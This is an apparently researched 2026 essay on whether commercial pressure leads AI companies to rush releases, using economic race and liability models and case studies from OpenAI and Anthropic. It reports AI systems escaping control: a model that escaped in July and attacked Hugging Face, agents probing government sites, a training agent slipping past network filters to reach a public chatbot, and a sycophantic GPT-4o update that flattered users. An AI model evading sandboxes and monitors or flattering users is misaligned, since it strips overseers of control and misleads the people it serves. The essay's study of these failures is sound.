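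A lower share price would also affect the staff. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but an adjusted profit of $2.463 billion excluding stock-based pay and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. If the adjustment excludes nothing else, stock-based pay came to about $1 billion in three months. When the shares fall, that pay is worth less and rivals can hire people away more easily. Employees who work on a safety review may also own shares whose price depends on the result. Their stake has grown with the company's value, but how much a delay would reduce it depends on investors' mood, which has no steady relation to capability.

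### Slower research

AI companies use their models to build the next ones, so delaying a more capable model sets their research back further. If a new model would make a company's research 20 percent faster, going without it for six weeks loses 1.2 weeks of work at the old pace. If the model would double the speed of research, the company loses six weeks of work. The next model then arrives later too, along with any help it would have given.

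Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to produce better AI, and reports its claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In its amended prospectus of November 2, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In another amendment on November 10, it said it had met the definition, judging by what it expected of future models. Under this plan, a few weeks without the best model would set Anthropic back further each year.

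But holding back a release doesn't have this effect if employees can keep using the model. Anthropic had no plan to release the stronger internal model covered by its August 2026 risk report, yet it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Delay sets back research only when a company stops training a model or keeps it from its own staff. Those earlier stops are therefore harder to accept, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that they can matter as much as the decision to release.

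### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can reward caution as well as punish it. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company benefits from adopting a responsible practice, and its competitors then copy it to get the same benefit. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers and the media. Competitors can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the industry.

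The mechanism is plausible, especially for recruitment, where a few hundred people can choose among a handful of employers. The evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own observation, and he is more confident about recruits than about customers. The mechanism works best for practices that outsiders can see. A candidate can easily find out that a company publishes risk reports but would rarely hear that its staff spent three extra weeks on testing.

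If competitors copy a company's practice of waiting, the company loses its advantage with recruits, but it also loses less by waiting because its rivals are waiting too. Over time, this benefit could outweigh the lost advantage, but only if its most important rivals care about the same recruits and customers.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A company can influence others more when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. The same reasoning can become an argument against delay, because a company that loses its lead by holding back a release also loses influence over everyone else's safety. If Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", as Amodei says, then any customers and recruits its restraint attracted did not fully make up for the loss, at least at the time.

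Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought that withholding Mythos was unusual for a company preparing to sell shares but could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic was then worth about $380 billion. Its value rose afterward, but so did its revenue, and nobody can say how much withholding Mythos contributed. As models become more capable, recruits and customers may care more about safety and reward it more, but there is little evidence yet on how strong this effect is.

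### The cost of a public failure

A release that goes badly wrong could cost a company far more than six weeks of growth. If an accident drove away a tenth of Anthropic's business for a year, the company would lose $6.8 billion at the third quarter's rate. A six-week hold that costs $2.0 billion would then pay for itself only if it lowered the probability of such an accident by at least 30 percentage points. If the hold costs $0.5 billion, about 7 points are enough. A company that would lose half its business has a much stronger reason to wait, because the hold would need to lower the probability by only about 6 points at the higher cost, or 1.5 at the lower.

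When an accident would be ruinous and a hold costs little, the arithmetic supports the view that safety pays. The support is weaker for ordinary faults, since few holds would lower the chance of an accident by 30 points. Damage to the company's business is part of its share of the cost of error, so it does not reduce the cost of delay. That damage does grow with capability, because customers who rely on a model for more of their work have more reason to leave when it fails. But they may have no better alternative if every competitor's model has similar faults.

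### Large reserves and slower spending

Anthropic can afford to wait six weeks. Nolan reported that it had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including cash, short-term investments and a credit line. Its stock market debut in November raised $81 billion and was the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated two days before trading began. Including a private sale to seven technology companies and extra shares sold by the underwriters, Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion after fees, Zinner reports. That total includes $12.5 billion that Google and the chip maker AMD had already agreed to provide on certain conditions.

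The liquidity and the new money total over $260 billion, before subtracting any spending since September. That is more than three times the commitments due within a year and over 100 times the $2.0 billion from the worked example. Even the worst case in the table, $9.5 billion, would not threaten the company's survival.

Reserves help a company withstand a loss but don't reduce it. A rich company still earns more by releasing early, so its cash helps only if its leaders want to wait and would otherwise fear running out of money. A poorer competitor with the same contracts might be unable to wait. Reserves also don't grow automatically with capability. They depend on how much investors will provide, and a company that raises money by promising rapid growth gives itself a reason to hurry. In a pause lasting years, about $900 billion in commitments would matter more than $260 billion in reserves.

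Some people think going slower would be good for business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". Anthropic's accounts give this some support. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, largely because of expensive short-term computing, and it went from an operating profit to a loss. It expects to replace that computing with cheaper capacity of its own, so if it trained its next model later, it could do more of the work at the lower price.

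Anthropic's suppliers might see this differently. Five of the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they gain when it spends faster. Zinner says suppliers also have contractual rights over some of Anthropic's financing, but that there is no evidence they have used them to pressure the company.

A company that slows its spending saves money almost entirely by training later or training less. By the time a model reaches its last safety review, the company has already paid to train it, so holding it back saves only the cost of running it for customers. Saving money is therefore a reason to be careful about starting a training run, but a much weaker reason to stop the release of a finished model.

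## Why a company and the public weigh the same release differently

The argument's third premise is that a company pays for only part of the harm it causes by releasing now instead of waiting. If it paid for all of that harm, the sales it would lose by waiting would not distort its decision.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault. A driver worried about the brakes can buy another make, but a pedestrian in the car's path has no such influence over the manufacturer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected companies to spend too little on preventing such harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face was, like the pedestrian, a third party without a customer's influence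 over the company responsible.

Customers, courts and regulators can each make a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. In 2019, Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, thought these pressures were weaker for AI than for other products. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have too many contributors for a court to hold any one company liable. California and the European Union have since made rules for the most capable models, so regulators now apply more pressure than they did in 2019.

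### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

A court cannot collect more than a company has, even if it charges the company for every dollar of damage. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either one takes everything. He also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even when the risk to society is too great, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

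The same reasoning gives a simple rule for releases. Let B be what the company gains by releasing now instead of after more testing, q the chance of a fault that the testing would catch, H the harm from that fault, and A the company's assets, which are all its owners stand to lose. A company that cares only about profit releases if B is greater than q times the smaller of H and A. Someone who counts all the harm waits if q × H is greater than B.

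Suppose B is $3 billion, q is 0.5 percent and A is $100 billion.

| Harm if the fault gets through | Company's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $600 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

The company's expected loss equals the total expected loss to everyone when an accident would cause up to $100 billion in harm. Above that, the company's expected loss stays at $0.5 billion however bad the accident is. Counting all the harm changes the decision only when the harm exceeds $600 billion, because below that the expected harm is still smaller than the gain from releasing. At $1 trillion, the company releases even though the expected harm is greater than its gain. It would wait only if the chance of a fault were above 3 percent, ten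 times the level at which waiting becomes better for everyone as a whole.

Limited assets are one reason the company's share of the harm might shrink as accidents get bigger, as the earlier argument required. In this example, the company bears 100 percent of the harm from a $100 billion accident but 10 percent of the harm from a $1 trillion one.

But greater capability widens the gap only if the possible harm grows faster than the company's worth. In this example, a company worth over $600 billion would wait if it expected to lose everything. The attack Amodei fears could do more damage than Anthropic was worth in the spring of 2026, so the limit on what a company can lose could begin to matter even for the largest companies. It matters much sooner for a small developer with a strong model and little else to lose.

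The most a company can lose already includes its reputation, so fear of losing customers doesn't raise that limit. Reputation and liability still restrain companies when the possible losses are below the limit. Drug makers also profit from getting to market early, yet they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make established industries pay for more of their failures.

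The kind of liability also affects whether a company tests. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose extra testing lowers the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 3.5 percent. Under strict liability, the testing saves the company 0.5 percent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is not worth a $3 billion delay. Under a negligence rule that requires the testing, a company that tests owes nothing if an accident happens. Testing then saves it 4 percent of $100 billion, or $4 billion, so it tests. This is why Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. But a court can apply such a rule only if it knows how much testing is enough, which is hard to judge for AI.

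Insurance could in principle make a company pay, through its premiums, for harm beyond its assets. But a company has little reason to buy that much cover. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that someone else would otherwise bear. Insurers may not want to sell the cover either. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

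### Benefits the company cannot charge for

The public also gains from releases in ways that bring the company no money. A customer who would have paid $1,000 a month for a model but pays $200 gains the other $800. If a hospital's software supplier uses the model to repair security flaws, the hospital's patients are safer, though the patients pay the AI company nothing. A company that ignores these benefits undervalues a release, which partly offsets its incentive to release too early.

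*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out when the two errors cancel, starting with a single company that can release a product now or test it first. The company's timing is also best for the public if the ratio of harm it doesn't pay for to harm it does equals the ratio of benefits it can't charge for to its profit. In the $1 trillion accident, the company pays $100 billion and doesn't pay the other $900 billion, a ratio of nine to one. It gains $3 billion from releasing now, so the errors cancel only if other people gain $27 billion from having the model sooner. If they gain more, the company is too cautious.

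Much less can justify a particular release. In this example, the total expected loss is $5 billion and the company's gain is $3 billion, so the release is worthwhile overall if other people gain more than $2 billion from it, which is quite possible for a model with millions of users. The company ignores most of the harm, but its decision may still be right by luck. That becomes less likely as the danger grows. If the harm were $2 trillion, other people would have to gain more than $7 billion.

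Part of B may also not be a gain to the public. If $2 billion of the $3 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's equally good model, the release only moves that money from one company to another. Other people would then have to gain more than $4 billion, instead of $2 billion, to justify the $1 trillion risk.

### What a rival changes

A rival can make a company hurry even if the company would pay for all the harm. The following example uses invented figures in a simple case of Choi and colleagues' model of two competitors.

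Two companies have built similar AI models, and there is a 10 percent chance that both models have the same dangerous fault. If the companies wait one period, testing is certain to find the fault, and neither releases a faulty model. A safe model earns $10 billion a period, which the companies share equally if both release at the same time. A faulty one does $100 billion of damage before its makers withdraw it, and they have to pay for all of it. A company that releases one period before its rival keeps 70 percent of the market in the next period. The table gives one company's expected profit over both periods.

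| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Company releases early | $5.3 billion | $4.0 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by releasing early. The same is true of the rival, so both release early and expect $4.0 billion each. This is worse for both companies' shareholders, because each company would expect $4.5 billion if both waited. Only competition makes them release early. A single company that owned both models would wait, because it would expect $9 billion by waiting and $8 billion by releasing early.

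Now suppose the single company can pay at most $50 billion in damages. In the first period it expects to earn $9 billion and pay $5 billion, so it releases the untested model even though it has no rival. The expected damage is still $10 billion. This time the company rushes because it is pursuing profit with limited liability.

Competition can also delay releases. Choi and colleagues find that when testing is imprecise, each company may wait to learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. Competition is more likely to cause early releases when being first brings a large and lasting advantage, and when the companies' models tend to share faults. If the danger is high enough, a company won't release early, whether or not it has a rival.

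### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older and better-known model of an AI race, in which profit plays no part. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

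Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But with n equally matched teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

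With two teams, enmity e = 1 and the importance of capability μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because capability then matters more to the result and a team gains less by reducing safety.

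Most surprisingly, the probability of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know how capable each of them is. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. More competitors usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

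*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters. Dividing the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### When danger makes companies slow down

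In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, whereas real companies can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this difference can reverse some of the conclusions. They model two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

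Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller proportion β. A firm that races gains 1 − g more units of capability per period than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is below this extra growth, the firms race because the growth is worth the risk. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the rate of disaster is above that amount, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

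If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms may either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example at 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. The leader therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both held back.

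In this model, greater danger can make companies more careful, and it helps if they can see what their rivals are doing. A firm that sees a rival speeding up can respond, so the rival has less to gain from speeding up. Restraint in the middle range lasts only if firms can't hide new technology for long before release. This is a practical problem because companies do keep stronger models in-house.

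If Fudenberg and Koh are right, companies might eventually slow down on their own as AI becomes more dangerous, even without a veto. But the firms in their model hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits. They would not hold back to prevent a disaster that cost the public $1 trillion but left both firms in business. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted the public's losses. The leading firm also slows down only if it is already fairly close to a safe level. If its AI is too far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much, so the firm keeps racing.

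### What cooperation would take

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and study firms that cannot restart once they stop. In their model, two rivals always push the technology at least as far as a single firm would, and may push it further. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Learning sooner usually helps, but it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

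Askell and colleagues describe the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them be more cautious, but none wants to be cautious alone. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so and gains a lot when everyone cooperates. It also helps if the company loses little when others don't cooperate, gains little by being the one that doesn't, and would suffer badly if nobody did.

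In the example of the two companies with similar models, if the early company keeps 70 percent of the market, releasing early pays more even when the rival is certain to wait, so trust makes no difference. If the early company keeps only 60 percent, releasing alone brings in $4.4 billion, slightly less than the $4.5 billion each company gets if both wait. But a company that waits while its rival releases gets $3.6 billion, compared with $4.0 billion if it releases too, so it should wait only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. If the early company keeps only 55 percent, waiting pays more whatever the rival does.

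Much depends, then, on how valuable it is to be first. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, think the advantage is small. They argue that rivals quickly copy AI advances and that few AI products become more useful to each customer as more people join, an effect that lets the first company in some markets stay dominant. Askell and colleagues wrote that the assumption of a first-mover advantage might turn out to be false. Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly while it withheld Mythos, which gives these doubts some support. Companies may still rush a release if they believe the advantage is large.

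### Founders and staff would suffer too

A company's founders and employees would also suffer in any catastrophe they caused, so one might expect them to take as much care as anyone. For the worst disasters, this is a serious objection to the rule based on the company's assets, because someone who expects to die in an accident has no reason to care how much a court could collect.

The objection is weaker for a less severe disaster. If an attack by AI agents did $1 trillion of damage, the founders would probably survive, and creditors could not normally take their houses to pay the company's debts. Limited liability makes the most difference in cases like this, where the harm far exceeds the company's assets but the decision-makers can expect to survive.

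The people who decide on a release may accept more risk than others would, even when a disaster would kill everyone, because they get a much larger share of the profit, fame or influence if things go well. An executive might accept a 1 percent chance of death in return for a vast fortune, while a member of the public would face the same risk for a slightly better chatbot.

Rivalry weakens the objection further. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team gets nothing after a disaster, whoever causes it, yet teams still cut corners on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner of a race gets a large enough advantage, competitors go ahead as if the risk did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe would be. A founder who believes a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month has little hope of avoiding the danger by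 waiting, and could lose the prize by doing so.

### Profit, rivalry and optimism

States and nonprofits can race too, which suggests that profit isn't the only cause of haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival country seemed unacceptable. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

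An experiment also suggests that rivalry itself matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain these choices. A game is very different from a company's decision about a release, but this one shows that people can behave this way even without investors to answer to.

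OpenAI worried about a race while it was still a nonprofit with no investors. Its 2018 Charter promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was promising zero enmity toward such a rival, and teams with zero enmity choose full safety. But a nonprofit that trusts only itself to build AI safely has high enmity and may race as hard as any company.

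Profit can add to that enmity, because a company that loses a market to a rival loses income, staff and perhaps its independence. Even without a rival, profit causes haste when the company doesn't have to pay for all the harm, as with the single company with $50 billion. Rivalry can cause haste even when companies pay for all the harm.

A company can also release a product too soon because it sincerely underestimates the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for developers who expect less harm from their product than the rest of society does. If the chance of a $1 trillion accident is 0.5 percent, the expected harm is $5 billion. A company that puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects only $1 billion of harm, so it would release the product for a gain of $3 billion even if it counted all the harm to other people. Profit may encourage such optimism, but researchers can also be too hopeful because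 they love their work.

An independent veto holder with no stake in the revenue would have no reason to ignore harm beyond the company's assets, and may be less inclined to believe a convenient estimate of the risk. A veto at one company would do much less to address rivalry. If one of the two companies with similar models must wait and the other releases early, the cautious company's expected profit falls from $4.0 billion to $2.7 billion and its rival's rises to $5.3 billion. The public still faces a 10 percent chance of $100 billion in damage, because the rival's model has the same fault.

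## Has commercial pressure changed safety decisions?

Economic reasoning can explain why a company might rush a release, but finding out whether it did requires looking at its actual decisions. Commercial pressure changed a decision if the company would have decided differently without it. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, but they can ask what the company decided, what signs of pressure there were, how the company replied, and what else could explain the decision.

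Commercial pressure can shorten a safety review or make it less careful, and it can lead executives to release a model despite what the review found. There is good evidence that a launch schedule has shortened a review at OpenAI, but much less evidence that executives at any company have overridden a clear warning.

### Launches without the safety board

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models before launch. Two launches allegedly bypassed it, and both came up in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. One complaint was that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had tested a version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed it. The other concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Most accounts place the Microsoft test in India, although Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) connects India with GPT-4 Turbo.

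Microsoft had a commercial interest in trying the model early. But two companies working on the same product can also misunderstand whose review applies to a test. The press accounts of that day's testimony contain no evidence of a deadline or a sales target.

The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo is more serious. McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had told him the model didn't need review by the safety board. Even if she is right, that wouldn't establish a commercial motive, because he might have misunderstood the lawyers or thought a model so similar to the last one didn't need a review.

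David Schizer, a Columbia law professor hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, was asked to assume their version of events was true. On that assumption, he said, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and had no firsthand knowledge of the events, but his reasoning is sound. Models of that generation could do little damage compared with Astra, so skipping a review probably did the public no harm. But a chief executive who can skip a review could do it again when a launch is worth billions rather than millions.

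The trial did not settle what happened, since the judge had told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI", according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company gradually became more focused on products and eliminated both of its teams for long-term safety. About half of her own team, she said, left the company instead of taking other jobs there. When OpenAI's lawyers suggested that the mission required huge amounts of computing power, she answered that commercial products needed it but the mission might not. But she also thought Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety, and in 2023 she had signed a letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft.

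If Campbell is right, commercial pressure may affect safety mainly through hiring and budgets. A company with fewer people looking for problems will find fewer of them, and its executives will have fewer warnings to override. But closing a team doesn't always end its work. When OpenAI closed a team, it moved some of the team's work to other parts of the company.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The company invited staff to a launch party before it had begun testing the model for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush these tests to meet the launch date. The Post reported that testers fit them into a single week despite complaints from employees.

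OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI had also held back some of the model's audio and visual features to continue safety work on them. A representative of the testing team said that a week had been enough but that the timing was "squeezed", and recalled the team saying afterward, "Let's not do it again."

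The same representative said the team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the internal advisers who would read the results that they would have little time. He said that in April he had agreed with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

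The fallback was a good idea because it lowered the cost of acting on bad results. If a launch is worth $100 million and the earlier version would bring in $80 million, rejecting the new version costs $20 million instead of $100 million. But the plan could help only if a week of testing was enough to find a problem and the advisers had time to recognize it.

GPT-4o's release is the clearest known case of a launch date shortening a safety review, since a member of the testing team confirmed that time was short. It is weaker evidence that the date changed the decision to release, because employees expected the model to pass and a longer review might have ended the same way. The team was also using a new procedure on a major model for the first time, so inexperience could explain some of the rush.

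A model can pass its safety review and cause no catastrophe even if its testers had too little time. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a dangerous fault, which a full review would find 90 percent of the time and a one-week review 60 percent of the time. The shorter review quadruples the chance of releasing a faulty model, from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. Yet 98 models out of 100 would have no such fault, and the short review would look adequate for them.

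Some employees thought the haste went beyond one launch. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o came out and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned that February, before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier ones.

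In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models to days. That fits what Saunders described, but a shorter review is not always worse, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. To tell whether the reviews had become weaker, we would need to know which checks OpenAI had dropped and whether testers still had time to follow up on odd results.

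### An update that users liked

Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. With only the testers' impressions as grounds for holding the update back, the company went by the users' approval and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call".

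OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI mentions no deadline, rival or revenue target in its account, and a delay would have done the business little harm. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and expected this one to be so subtle that it made no announcement. A company that cared only about money might well have waited, to avoid an embarrassing withdrawal.

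Commercial interest may have influenced the decision through the measurements used to evaluate the model. The trial with users recorded thumbs-up ratings, preferences between versions, and how people used the model. These measures can favor a model that people enjoy and return to, whether or not it is good for them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The decision could go wrong without anyone putting profit ahead of safety, as long as the people deciding trusted a measure of popularity more than a tester's unease.

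An independent veto might not have stopped the update. Someone with no stake in the revenue would have seen good scores, satisfied users and a few vague doubts, and could reasonably have approved it too. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used those tests mainly to track progress.

OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over such behavior even when user ratings look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept its promise to block such launches, because they would have to know when testers objected and what the company did next.

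### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a finished model, from most customers. The public waited from April to June 2026 for a model of that class. Anthropic was growing quickly and preparing to sell shares, so it had good commercial reasons to release sooner.

The restriction's cost is hard to estimate because revenue still grew very quickly that quarter. Safety may not have been the only motive. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is memorable advertising. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity later in the year, and if it was already short in the spring, it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone.

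Anthropic thought its competitors might need six to 12 months to catch up, which also made waiting easier. A company with that lead can delay a release by two months and still be first. Waiting two months with a rival three weeks behind would be much stronger evidence that safety outweighed sales.

Still, Mythos is the best single case against the view that companies always put sales first. Customers would have paid for the model, and no public disaster had ruled out a release. Early versions had behaved recklessly inside Anthropic, but the company could have kept quiet about that and gone ahead with the release.

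### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

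OpenAI was under pressure to move faster when it announced the slowdown. Its revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Liu, 2026). A company that cared only about its next few quarters would have had little reason to announce a slowdown.

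But the pause did little to change OpenAI's plans for the next few quarters. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that only later releases would be affected. Astra came out on September 3, about two weeks after the announcement. Liu also reported that some internet users suspected the pause was marketing, or that other companies might copy it as an excuse for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders can't tell whether a company stopped a run for safety or because it wasn't working.

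The new monitoring may take up more computing time than the pause did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitored work filled all of a company's machines, an overhead of roughly 20 percent would take up about a sixth of its computing capacity. Over a year, that equals almost nine weeks of computing, more than four times the amount lost in a two-week pause.

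Constantin also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated what the model could do. By that account, the main cause was misjudging the danger rather than wanting to save computing power.

OpenAI paused training again after an incident on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

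OpenAI had gone ahead with the run assuming that the model could not reach the live internet. It stopped the run, decided not to restart it, and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defenses further. The pause ended on October 1.

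ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers ran as usual throughout the pause, so OpenAI lost no immediate sales. It did lose up to eleven days of research on its best models, along with the abandoned run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the decision hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July, when it took a week to notice an attack in progress. This time it stopped work after an escape that did far less harm. By then it was also under much closer scrutiny, in part because its agents had probed government sites, as reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Another serious incident would have hurt the company far more than a short pause.

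### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Lotz reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it had better filters against misuse.

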